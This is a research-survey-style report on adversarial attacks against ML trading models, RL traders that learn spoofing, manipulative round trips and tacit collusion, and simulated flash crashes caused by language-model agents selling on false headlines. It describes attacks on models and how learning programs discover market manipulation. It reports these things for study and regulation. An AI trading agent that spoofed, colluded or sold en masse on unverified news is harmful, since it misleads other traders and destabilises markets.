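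Suppose sellers offer 200 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.04 and 500 at $10.05, and somebody adds an order to sell one share at $10.03. The new order takes second place in the model's list of sell offers. The offer at $10.04 and every later one move down a place, and the last one drops off. The order hardly changes the market, but it changes most of the numbers on that side of the model's input.

Wu and colleagues filled the empty prices behind the best buy and sell orders with minimum-size orders, which they did not compute against any model. DeepLOB, a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers, was the most accurate of the four models on the original data, but the added orders reduced its accuracy from 77.2% to 47.5%. The accuracy of logistic regression fell only from 52.9% to 49.3%.

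This looks like the ranking from the Nasdaq study, but the logistic regression's accuracy had little room to fall. With or without the extra orders, it mostly predicted that the price would stay about the same, which was correct in 47% of the test cases. DeepLOB did almost the same once the orders had disrupted its input. The LSTM lost 12.5 points, much more than the logistic regression, but was still more accurate, at 57.9%. A model can therefore be more sensitive to false orders and still be the better choice when they are present.

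*Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) then replaced the ranked list with a grid that has one entry for every possible price near the middle of the book, including prices with no orders. A one-share order now changes a single entry from zero to one and leaves the others where they were. In a second version, each entry is the total number of shares waiting up to that price. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers added small orders on both sides.

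| Model | Ranked list | Grid with running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0% → 49.4% | 54.2% → 54.2% |
| Multilayer network | 60.1% → 50.3% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| LSTM | 70.7% → 57.8% | 77.5% → 77.5% |
| DeepLOB | 77.3% → 51.4% | Not compatible |
| Temporal convolutional network | Not tested | 78.8% → 78.8% |

The loss disappeared for every model that could use the grid, and accuracy on the original data also improved. With the grid, the neural networks were more accurate than the linear model and no more sensitive to the extra orders. In this case, most of the weakness came from the ranked list.

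However, this test should be easy for the grid, because the small orders exploit a flaw in the ranked list that the grid doesn't have. Larger orders, or orders computed against a model that uses the grid, might still cause wrong predictions. The Nasdaq models' inputs also avoid the shifting entries of a ranked list, yet those models are easy to attack.

### Newer models and an untested ranking

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used computed false orders to compare linear models with newer order-book networks again, so it is unknown whether the ranking holds for newer models. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still uses the 2021 Nasdaq study to illustrate attacks on order-book forecasts.

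Recent results raise doubts about whether a firm must choose between an accurate network and a robust linear model. In *TLOB*, Berti and Kasneci (2025) adapted a simple multilayer network to order-book data and found that it beat more elaborate predictors. They then proposed a more complex predictor, also called TLOB, which is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

*StochLOB* (Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models on bitcoin order books from the Coinbase exchange. It measured each model by its F1 score, averaged over the three answers. The F1 score combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real moves it catches.

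| Model | Shortest forecast | Second-shortest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two linear models | 67.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepLOB | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| TLOB | 67.5% | 61.4% |

The linear model beat DeepLOB on both forecasts and TLOB on one. On data like these, a firm could use a linear model and give up little or no accuracy.

Abolghasemi and colleagues trained their own network on order books to which they had added artificial shocks. In some of the most turbulent periods, it was more stable than the same network trained without the shocks. But the shocks were random and the turbulence was genuine, so the test does not show how the network would respond to orders designed to mislead it.

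Other recent attacks use different kinds of input. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, had full access to a newer network and doubled the slope of its share-price forecasts by slightly altering the daily prices it received. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, reworded financial text and misled language models in 93.4% of attempts. These results show that newer models can also be attacked, but a trader cannot change past prices or news by sending orders to an exchange.

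A better test would need a market that reacts. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved a network that generates realistic streams of orders and cancellations for shares in Google's parent company. "Adversarial" here refers to a training method in which a second network learns to tell generated orders from real ones and the first learns to fool it. The method reduced the gap between the statistics of generated and real trading by about 17%.

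Such a simulator would let researchers add false orders to a market that responds to them, instead of replaying a fixed record. It would first have to reproduce how real traders respond to an unusual order, which Bismuth and colleagues suggest as a goal for later training.

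## Reinforcement-learning traders under attack, and training that hardens them

A bad decision can affect a reinforcement-learning trader's later decisions, unlike a price predictor's wrong forecast, because its policy chooses each action from both the state of the market and its own holdings, and each action changes those holdings. Suppose false data lead such a program to buy 100 shares at $100, and correct data return a minute later. If selling the shares costs a commission, the program may keep them while the price falls, although with correct data it would never have bought them.

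### Altering the data feed

Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, attacked two traders that used deep Q-networks. Such a network estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the program takes the action with the highest Q. If buying scores 0.50 and waiting scores 0.48, an attacker only has to change the input enough to make waiting score higher.

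The first trader used one-minute prices from the Russian stock market and could own at most one share. Its inputs were the last ten minutes of prices, whether it owned a share, and its profit or loss. The second came from TensorTrade, an open-source framework, and chose among 181 actions using hourly data. The attacker knew everything about both traders' networks and could alter the newest data before it reached them.

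For the first trader, changes of up to about 0.1% of the share price were often enough to change its action. When the attacker used the quicker of two methods every minute, 66% of the trader's actions changed. When it attacked in only a tenth of the minutes, 95% of the attempts worked. Each altered minute also stayed in the ten-minute window, so it could distort the next nine decisions.

The second trader was much harder to mislead. With the same method, only 6 of 242 attempts made it switch between buying, selling and waiting, and every attempt to force one particular action failed. Faghan and colleagues chart both traders' lost reward but give no totals. Judging by the charts' scale, the attacks that aimed for any wrong action changed the second trader's net worth by less than about $300, on a starting portfolio of $10,000 and ten bitcoin. The evidence that small changes to the data can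 do serious damage therefore comes mainly from the simpler trader.

A cruder attack, delivering the newest data one step late, also lowered the reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, and real data feeds sometimes lag. But one step was a minute or an hour, and a firm would probably notice a delay that long.

### An attacker that only trades

The attacker in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) is another reinforcement-learning trader that influences its victim only by placing orders in the same simulated market. The market reacts to those orders, unlike the recorded order books in the Nasdaq study.

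The three victims were a simple trader, an ensemble that picked the best of three learning methods, and a program from an industrial partner. Their inputs were the ten best prices on each side of the order book and several indicators of price trends. The attacker's reward combined its own wealth with the change it caused in the victim's decisions. Each victim traded for 50 simulated days in each of three market set-ups, with and without the attacker.

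Across all victims and markets, the average reward per step fell from 0.623 to −0.711. The table shows losses averaged over the three markets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Victim | Cut in the victim's profit | Attacker's loss, as a share of its budget | Daily return at which both lose the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trader | 88% | 17% | 19% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 26% | 35% |
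| Industrial program | 67% | 40% | 60% |

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though Ataiefard and Hemmati compare them to conclude that the attacker spends much less than the victim loses. The victim's loss is a share of its profit, while the attacker's is a share of the starting budget, which was the same for both traders. Suppose each starts with $100,000 and the simple trader would normally earn 5% in a day. The attack then costs the victim about $4,400 and the attacker about $17,000. Unless the victims were making extraordinary profits, the attacker lost more money than they did.

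Only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses came from trading directly with the attacker. The researchers infer that the attacker won mostly by creating order books unlike those the victims had seen in training. It could also have moved the price against the victims' holdings, which would hurt a hand-written rule too. Comparing the attacker with a trader that placed random orders of the same size, like the one in Miot's simulation, would help separate these explanations.

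Anyone with a trading account could try this kind of attack on a real exchange, but the size of the losses probably wouldn't carry over. The researchers describe the attacker as having no extra access, yet at each step it received the victim's inputs, action and resulting profit, and its reward depended partly on the victim's output probabilities. Real exchanges don't publish this information. On a real exchange, another trader's orders can still change what a learned policy does, even if that trader never touches the policy's data feed.

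### Training against a hostile market

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce a market maker that could cope with bad conditions by training it against an opponent that controlled the market. They used a standard model by Avellaneda and Stoikov, in which the market maker offers to buy one unit and sell one unit at each of 200 steps. The model has a price but no order book. At each step,

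change in price = 0.005 × b + random movement

chance that an offer trades ≈ 0.005 × A × e^(−kδ)

The drift b pushes the price up or down, A sets how often other traders arrive, and k sets how quickly they lose interest as the offer moves away from the current price. The market maker chooses each offer's distance δ from that price. In the normal market, b is 0, A is 140 and k is 1.5. An offer at a distance of 0.7 has a 24% chance of trading at each step. Over the session, about 49 units trade on each side, for a profit of roughly 69. At a distance of 1.4, each trade earns twice as much, but only 17 units trade on each side and the profit falls to 48.

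The opponent may choose any b from −5 to 5 and may change A and k by up to 25% either way. It sees the time and the market maker's inventory, the number of units it holds (negative if it has sold more than it bought). The game is zero-sum, so the opponent gains whatever the market maker loses. The opponent's best strategy for the drift is to push the price down when the market maker owns units and up when the market maker owes them. If the market maker holds ten units throughout a session with b at −5, it loses 50, which is most of a normal session's profit.

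Both programs start out untrained and learn at the same time, over a million sessions. Each trains one component to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. As the opponent gets better at punishing large inventories, the market maker learns to get rid of them by shifting its prices. Spooner and Savani then held each program's strategy fixed in turn and retrained the other. Neither found a better response, which suggests that the pair had come close to a Nash equilibrium.

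For comparison, they trained some market makers in the normal market and others in markets whose b, A and k were drawn at random for each session. Some of these market makers had a penalty for holding inventory in their reward. The table shows how the market makers performed in 100,000 sessions of the normal market.

| Training market | Penalty at each step | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Average gap between buying and selling price |
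|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 67.0 | 12.0 | 1.42 |
| Normal | 0.001 × inventory² | 66.1 | 7.4 | 1.44 |
| Normal | 0.01 × inventory² | 63.4 | 6.8 | 1.60 |
| Random | None | 66.7 | 11.8 | 1.36 |
| Opponent controls b | None | 65.5 | 6.9 | 1.43 |
| Opponent controls b, A and k | None | 65.1 | 6.7 | 1.44 |

Training against the full opponent lowered average profit by about 3% and its standard deviation by 44%. An opponent that controlled only A or only k brought no such benefit, because it could reduce the number of trades but could not punish the market maker for holding inventory.

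A small inventory penalty achieved most of the same improvement without an opponent. The stronger argument for training against an opponent is that the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty and the market maker may cope better when conditions change. When Spooner and Savani moved market makers trained in the normal market to random markets, average profit stayed the same but its variance rose by 98%, compared with 86% for those trained in random markets. They report that training against the opponent gave better results here too, but don't give a percentage.

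### Harsher markets and a fixed benchmark

In a flash crash, trades move the price and make further trades more likely, but the original model leaves out both effects. Yang and Xu (2026) added them in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* and let the opponent control their strength. They also gave the market maker an LSTM network to interpret its recent history.

Each market maker's score was its average result in the worst tenth of sessions. In one of the harshest markets, which had a strong upward drift, few traders, clustered orders and price impact, the new market maker made 10.7. One trained by the older adversarial method made 4.5, and one trained only in the normal market lost 4.9.

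These results may partly reflect how fast each program learned. In the normal market, the new market maker earned an average of 27.0 and the conventionally trained one 15.0, whereas Spooner and Savani's earned about 65 with the same drift, volatility and trading rates. Yang and Xu trained theirs for 800,000 steps, far fewer than in the earlier study, so more training would probably have improved them considerably.

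Neither study compares its market makers with a hand-written rule, although Avellaneda and Stoikov had derived a formula for the best prices when the market's parameters are known. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) compares a learned market maker with a closed-form optimal solution. According to the study, the learned program can work well in a simulated market with clustered orders and changing spreads, drift and volatility. This is closer to a test of learning against fixed rules, but it covers changes in the market rather than attempts to mislead the trader.

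*Robust Market Making* (2025) extends Spooner and Savani's approach to a market maker that can decline to offer prices. Declining could protect the firm in a crash, but it could also make the market more fragile because other traders would find fewer buy orders, as they did in May 2010.

### Why this training does not cover false orders

Adversarial training prepares the market maker for a range of real market conditions. It looks for the policy π whose profit is highest under the worst parameters the opponent can choose:

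choose π to maximise the lowest profit over all allowed values of b, A and k

A spoofer changes what the program observes without changing the parameters b, A and k. A policy that does well for every allowed value of those parameters can therefore still choose badly when the observation is false.

Like the zero-intelligence traders in the Michigan simulations, Spooner and Savani's market maker ignores the order book, so a false order cannot mislead it directly. Its only inputs are the time and its inventory. A spoofer can still cause it losses by misleading other traders and moving the price.

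Suppose a firm adds the order imbalance to the program's inputs and trains it against the same kind of opponent. If heavy sell orders in training are always followed by real falls, the program will learn to lower its prices quickly when it sees them. A spoofer can then trigger the same response with a false sell order, even though the drift is zero. Training against severe falls might strengthen this response and make the attack easier, though the program's small inventory would still limit some of the damage. To prepare the program for spoofing, the firm would need a training opponent that can post and cancel orders the program can see.

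### False lessons from a simulator

Such training needs a simulator in which other traders respond realistically to orders. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) found serious flaws in one such simulator, LOBGAN. LOBGAN is a neural network, trained on real order data, that generates each new order from a summary of the order book and recent trading.

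LOBGAN relied too much on the imbalance at the best prices. Waiting orders moved its prices more than market orders did, which the researchers had not expected. They exploited this with a simple strategy that kept an order to buy 200 shares one tick behind the best bid and a much smaller sell order on the other side. The price rose as the strategy accumulated shares, and the strategy made a profit even after selling them all at the end. This was not spoofing, because the researchers let the orders trade.

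A reinforcement-learning market maker trained in the LOBGAN simulator saw only its inventory and the gap between the best prices, but it found similar tricks. When it owed shares, it placed a large sell order three ticks from the best price, which pushed the price down. It had learned to rely on a price response that may not occur in real markets. The CFTC's expert, for example, estimated that even large waiting orders barely moved the price of the E-mini. A policy that also read the order book could learn in such a simulator to rely too much on the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and so follow a spoofer's orders.

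Coletta and colleagues tried three fixes. Giving LOBGAN more information about the market reduced the simple strategy's profit to about zero and kept the simulation realistic. Removing the imbalance at the best prices also stopped the strategy, but simulated prices then drifted by more than 20% from the opening price. In the third version, LOBGAN used the imbalance over a random number of price levels, from one to five. The strategy lost money, and prices drifted by around 10%.

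The researchers tested the repaired versions with hand-written strategies, so a newly trained policy might still find other flaws. They suggest training the simulator alongside reinforcement-learning agents that search for such flaws, which would apply the idea behind Spooner and Savani's game to the simulated market.

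## Learning programs that discover manipulation themselves

The market maker trained in the LOBGAN simulator learned to push the price with its own large orders, although nobody had programmed it to. Manipulation can therefore begin without anyone intending it, because a program rewarded only for profit may learn to mislead other traders if doing so is profitable. The evidence so far comes from theory and simulated markets, and some of it depends heavily on how the researchers set up the market.

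### How a market maker comes to spoof

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas model a market-making program that acts at regular intervals, such as every five seconds. At each step it can post a limit order for one unit at the best price, post a large limit order there, send a market order, or do nothing. It cancels any unfilled limit order before the next step. The researchers define spoofing as a sequence of two actions, in which the program posts a large order on one side of the book and, at the next step, an order on the other side.

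The program's choice depends on its inventory and on the tilt of the book. The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance at the best prices is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and otherwise neutral. The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α × inventory²

where α sets how much the firm dislikes holding inventory. A low α means that it tolerates the risk well.

Spoofing can pay because a waiting order is more likely to trade when the opposite side of the book is heavy. These are the chances that an order at the best price filled within five seconds on Nasdaq in April 2023:

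| Share | Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Sell | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Apple | Buy | 62.1% | 52.1% | 46.9% |
| Cisco | Sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Cisco | Buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Cartea and colleagues prove that a program that finds the best strategy will spoof, for some values of α, if the market meets two conditions. First, sell orders must fill more often, and buy orders less often, as the book shifts from sell-heavy to buy-heavy. Second, sell orders must fill more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one. They report that all six shares they examined meet these conditions, although one Tesla figure misses by 0.01 percentage points. The miss matters little because a program may also learn to spoof in markets that don't meet the conditions.

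A two-step calculation with the Cisco figures shows the role of α. Suppose the market maker holds two units, the gap between the best buy and sell prices is one cent, and sell orders outweigh buy orders in the book unless the market maker changes the balance. Each filled limit order earns half a cent.

| Actions | Expected earnings | Expected inventory penalty | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
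| Buy one, then buy one | 0.185 cents | 10.8 × α | below 0.003 cents |
| Large buy order, then sell one | 0.181 cents | 9.3 × α | 0.003 to 0.061 cents |
| Sell one, then sell one | 0.067 cents | 7.4 × α | above 0.061 cents |

A cautious firm's program just tries to sell. A more tolerant firm's program places a large buy order and accepts the risk that it will fill, because the order raises the chance of the next sale from 6.7% to 17.7%. At very low values of α, the program keeps buying instead. The full model has no last step but has the same order of preferences, and Cartea and colleagues conclude that more tolerance for inventory generally leads to more frequent spoofing. A narrower gap between the best buy and sell prices shrinks the range of α in which spoofing is worthwhile, and with no gap the range disappears.

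Not all of this would be spoofing in the legal sense. In an example based on Amazon shares, the large order was the best choice only when the market maker gained from having it filled, because it could quickly resell the shares it had bought. The Cisco example also had a range of α in which the market maker was better off if the large order did not fill, which is much closer to what Sarao did.

The model also makes spoofing safer than it is. In the model, at most one unit of the large order can fill, whereas a real spoofer's entire order could. The model also assumes that the large order always tilts the book for the next step, although the researchers found that their conditions still hold if it only makes a tilt meaningfully more likely. Other traders in the model never learn to ignore the order. As in Fabre and Challet's crypto study, the data presumably reflect mostly genuine orders,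 so false ones may have less effect. The theorem describes the best possible strategy, which a real program may fail to find.

Cartea and colleagues also studied two market-making programs that learn while trading against each other. The programs learned to coordinate, with one exploiting the tilt the other had created.

### Profitable round trips

A program can also move prices with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a trader that starts and ends each 21-step session with no shares. Each trade permanently changes the price by

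θ × size^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. There is also a temporary cost, which makes large trades more expensive. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. Timber Hill's program in Oslo was close to the extreme case, δ = 0, in which size makes no difference.

The trader can therefore profit as Larsen and Veiby did, by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling in a few large trades. If the trader must use one size for all purchases and another for all sales, the best plan under the researchers' formula is to buy about 0.18 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.1 units in each of the last three. The purchases raise the price by 0.0015 in total, and the sales lower it by 0.0003. The average profit after costs is about 0.0010.

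For a benchmark without this restriction, Tsaknaki and colleagues gave a numerical optimiser the true formula and parameters and ran it from 500 random starting points. They compared two ways of learning from limited data. The first uses the correct formula, estimates its parameters from simulated large orders, and optimises with those estimates. The second uses a reinforcement-learning program that is given neither the formula nor the parameters. The program trained for 500 sessions and chooses how much to trade based on the time, the price and its inventory.

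The table shows average profits in ten-thousandths over 1,000 new sessions. For the estimated parameters, it averages 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Best plan with two trade sizes | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Optimiser, parameters estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
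| Optimiser, parameters estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At the two lower volatilities, the learning program earned about a fifth of the benchmark. It still did far better than the correct formula with parameters estimated from 500 orders, because bad estimates led the optimiser to make expensive trades. With parameters estimated from 5,000 orders, the formula beat the learning program at the lowest volatility.

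No method made a statistically reliable profit at the highest of the three volatility settings, which is the most realistic because the researchers derived it from Microsoft's share price. The learning program made reliable profits only when volatility was less than a fifth of that level.

The reward also gave the program more help than the title suggests. As published, it adds price times quantity for every purchase, which rewards the program for buying at each step, and the session's rules force it to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first. It still had to learn how much to trade, but the set-up had largely given it the pattern of buying first and selling last. The study is therefore better evidence that a program can tune a manipulative strategy than that it can discover one from profit alone.

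### Speculators that plan ahead

Several speculators who coordinate may be able to move a price much further than one can alone. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents joint research with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on whether learning programs can coordinate in this way without communicating. Their simulated market contains a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means, and positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

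Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. The speculators buy until the price reaches $103. The feedback investors see the rise and buy, which takes the price to $105. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to $102. The speculators' profit comes from the feedback investors' response to price changes, which is β in the feedback formula.

Speculators face two problems in coordinating this. Once the price is far above the share's value, each is tempted to sell before the others. And if the price never rises that far, the others can do little to punish a speculator who stopped cooperating. Dou reports that the programs solved both problems with price triggers. A related study, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026), explains that if the price passes a certain threshold, the programs start to trade aggressively against one another. Each program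 has learned that failing to cooperate leads to this aggressive trading, so it accepts a smaller profit now.

The programs use Q-learning with a table instead of a neural network. When feedback trading was strong, programs that could anticipate how their actions would change the market learned to inflate prices and then let them collapse. They could also do the reverse, driving a price too low and then buying back. Goldstein (2026) reports that a basic version, which only reacts to past results, did not produce the same price pattern. The paper describes the end of the pattern as a crash-like reversal but gives no figure for its size.

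Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because a program, unlike a person, doesn't change its behavior because it is in a laboratory. But even if the program behaves the same way in a real market, the market around it will not. Real feedback investors may stop chasing prices after losing money, and well-funded arbitrageurs may sell as soon as a price looks too high. The result depends on enough investors repeating the same mistake.

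### Using information without creating a false signal

A learning program can profit from other traders' predictable orders without misleading anyone. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) trained a market-making program in a simulated order book where another program was buying or selling 300 units in equal pieces over 300 seconds. The market maker's inputs included whether this large order was under way and on which side.

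The market maker's Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the variability of returns, rose from about 40 to 150 during large buy orders and fell from 38 to −5 during large sell orders. The market maker had apparently not learned to use the information fully, because it tended to hold units during both kinds of order, which is the wrong position when a large seller is pushing the price down.

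The market maker's success did not raise the large trader's costs. When the large trader bought, its extra cost relative to the starting price fell from 7.05 basis points without the market maker to 0.24 with it. When it sold, the cost fell from 10.36 to 2.31. Some of the saving may reflect having another trader offering to buy and sell. A comparison with an otherwise identical market maker that didn't know about the order would have isolated the effect of the information.

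This market maker responded to real demand that somebody else had created, while the one in the spoofing model creates the appearance of demand and gains when others respond to it. Both may watch the same order book and be rewarded for the same thing, so nobody can tell from the reward alone which kind of program a firm has built. Exploiting information can still be illegal for other reasons, for example if a broker leaks a client's order.

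### Training the behaviour away

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tests whether a firm can keep a learning trading program profitable without letting it spoof. Byrd put a hand-written spoofer into a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise its sequences of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit, which found spoofing to be the best strategy without being told about it. Finally, he used the recogniser to change the trader's rewards and choice of actions. The trader stopped spoofing and still made money, but less than it would have made by spoofing.

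That lost profit is a problem when a firm's competitors don't train their programs in the same way. The recogniser also learned from only one hand-written spoofer, so it might miss a different form of manipulation that a trader finds while searching for profit.

Cartea and colleagues offer a check that needs no examples. They derive an upper limit on the values of α at which spoofing can be the best strategy in their model. The limit depends on fill rates, the gap between the best buy and sell prices, and how often the tilt of the order book changes. A firm could set α above this limit, but its market maker would then hold less inventory and pass up some honest trades.

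### Intent without a person who planned it

The US ban on spoofing requires intent, and Sarao's emails were evidence of it. If a firm's program learned to spoof by itself, the firm's emails might show only that it wanted a profitable market maker. The program's cancellations would not prove intent either, because in Cartea and colleagues' model it cancels every unfilled order after one step, including orders that were not manipulative. A firm that noticed the pattern in testing and used the program anyway would have a weaker defence, so the intent requirement might give firms a reason not to check for manipulation.

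Goldstein makes a similar point about collusion. Regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent, but his trading programs reached collusive profits without either. In very noisy markets they did so by mistake, because a few bad results had led them to avoid aggressive trading. He thinks regulators may have to change their approach.

In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders and trades that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so a regulator can act against them without proving intent. Cartea and colleagues note that the testing required by RTS 6 is also meant to catch unintended behaviour. They also point to a US rule that requires developers of trading algorithms to register as securities traders. This makes a person answerable to regulators, but a spoofing case still requires proof of intent.

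The spoofing ban would not apply to the round-trip trader or the Wharton speculators, because they make real trades and don't need to cancel orders. Authorities would have to use broader rules against manipulation. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two men under such rules even though they had known what they were doing.

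## Language-model trading agents in a simulated crash

The learning programs in the previous section moved prices because doing so earned them a profit. Language-model agents can crash a market without any such strategy if enough of them read the same false headline and sell within a few minutes of one another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how three language models respond to bad news and falling prices, then filled a simulated market with agents that respond the same way. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run. Simple controls outside the language model prevented these crashes, but a simulated version of the US exchanges' trading pause did not.

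### How three models respond to bad news

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions three times. A description gave the share's recent prices, which had changed by between −6% and +6% over the past five minutes. It also gave the agent's position of 300 shares, which the agent had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold, and could not look for a second source first.

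With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was holding them at a loss.

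Selling after a report of accounting trouble may be sensible for a single investor, but it is dangerous when hundreds of agents all sell everything. Wang and Saxena also tested news of a cut in the company's forecasts and of its chief executive's resignation, as well as a prompt that added analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice. These changes made little difference. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of news and prompt, and Luna in at least 20.

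The researchers then showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices, including the false 2013 tweet about the White House. The table shows how often each model sold.

| News | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| False press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False AP tweet, 2013, with "the President" in place of "Barack Obama" | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
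| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it usually sold on the SEC report, which named no source, and always sold on the Emulex press release. Luna's response therefore depended on the kind of news, so an attacker could choose a kind that leads it to sell.

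Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the tweet said "the President", but in only 28% when it said "Barack Obama", as the original did. Most of its other replies to the Obama version mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. Wang and Saxena think that Gemini had learned about the event in training. The name alone could also have revealed the hoax, because Obama was no longer president. Either way, a firm that tests its agents on famous hoaxes could overestimate their resistance to new ones.

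### A market with an anchor

The simulated market trades one share for an hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, and its price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Value traders know that the share is worth $100. They buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below that value and sell at the same rate for each dollar above it. The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share and rises to as much as five times that when the price has been volatile over the past minute, which imitates the loss of market depth in May 2010.

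Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, but not all at the same moment. Wang and Saxena chose this interval after timing TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents play the roles of analysts, traders and risk managers. Even its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision. The simulated agents buy or sell with the probabilities measured for one of the three models.

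Steady selling of r shares per second pushes the price down to r/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy shares as fast as they are sold. The researchers used two large sales that did not come from the agents, one of them designed to resemble the 2010 crash. The table compares these with the sales by 400 DeepSeek agents after the false headline, which reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15.

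| Source of the selling | Shares | Duration | Shares per second | Fall from the calculation | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sale | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Large sale, as in 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after the headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The calculation matches the price falls in the two steady sales almost exactly but underestimates the fall when the agents sell. Their orders arrive unevenly, in blocks of 300 shares, and when λ is at its highest, a single block lowers the price by 60 cents. Several blocks close together can therefore push the price well below its average path.

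### One headline, 400 sellers

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below $100 within the hour. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs, with 150 in 30%, and with 200 in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models was used.

In a typical run with 400 agents, nothing happens for four minutes while the agents process the headline. The price then drops to about $91 and recovers within minutes as the value traders buy. On average, the agents' owners end up with 5.2% less than if they had kept their shares.

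This crash needs very little of the feedback described at the start of this report. Luna's agents never sell because of a falling price, so their β is zero, yet 300 of them crashed the market every time because they all read the same news. The headline makes the first sale, S, very large and concentrates it in four minutes. The rise in λ then deepens the fall.

The simulated market reflected how the agents had responded to the real hoaxes. The AP tweet crashed the market in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

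### Selling into a fall

Feedback matters much more when a large sale starts the fall. The sale alone lowered the price by 9.2%. The average fall was 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, 17.3% with 400, and 23.7% with 800. The agents respond to the falling price and their own losses by selling, and their sales arrive four minutes later. In one run, these sales came near the end of the large sale and pushed the price from about $91 to $82.

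DeepSeek agents could also turn a modest fall into a crash. On its own, the small sale lowers the price by 2.6%, but it caused a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. Gemini's agents did less harm because they did some buying as the price fell, and 400 of them deepened the large fall only to 10.8%. Luna's agents made no difference.

The estimates for Gemini are uncertain because each probability comes from just nine answers, only a few of which were decisions to sell on price alone. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the small sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. For 400 DeepSeek agents and the large sale, the average fall varied much less, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

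How an agent trades also depends on its prompt. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that described the investor as a buy-and-hold saver, a value investor, a cautious retiree, a day trader or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. With these five kinds of investor, Luna's agents began responding to prices. Four hundred of them deepened the large fall from 9.2% to 12.7% and turned the small sale into a crash in every run. A firm that tested Luna with the original prompt would have concluded that β was zero, although its customers could change β by adding one sentence to the prompt.

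### Why the exchange pause did not start

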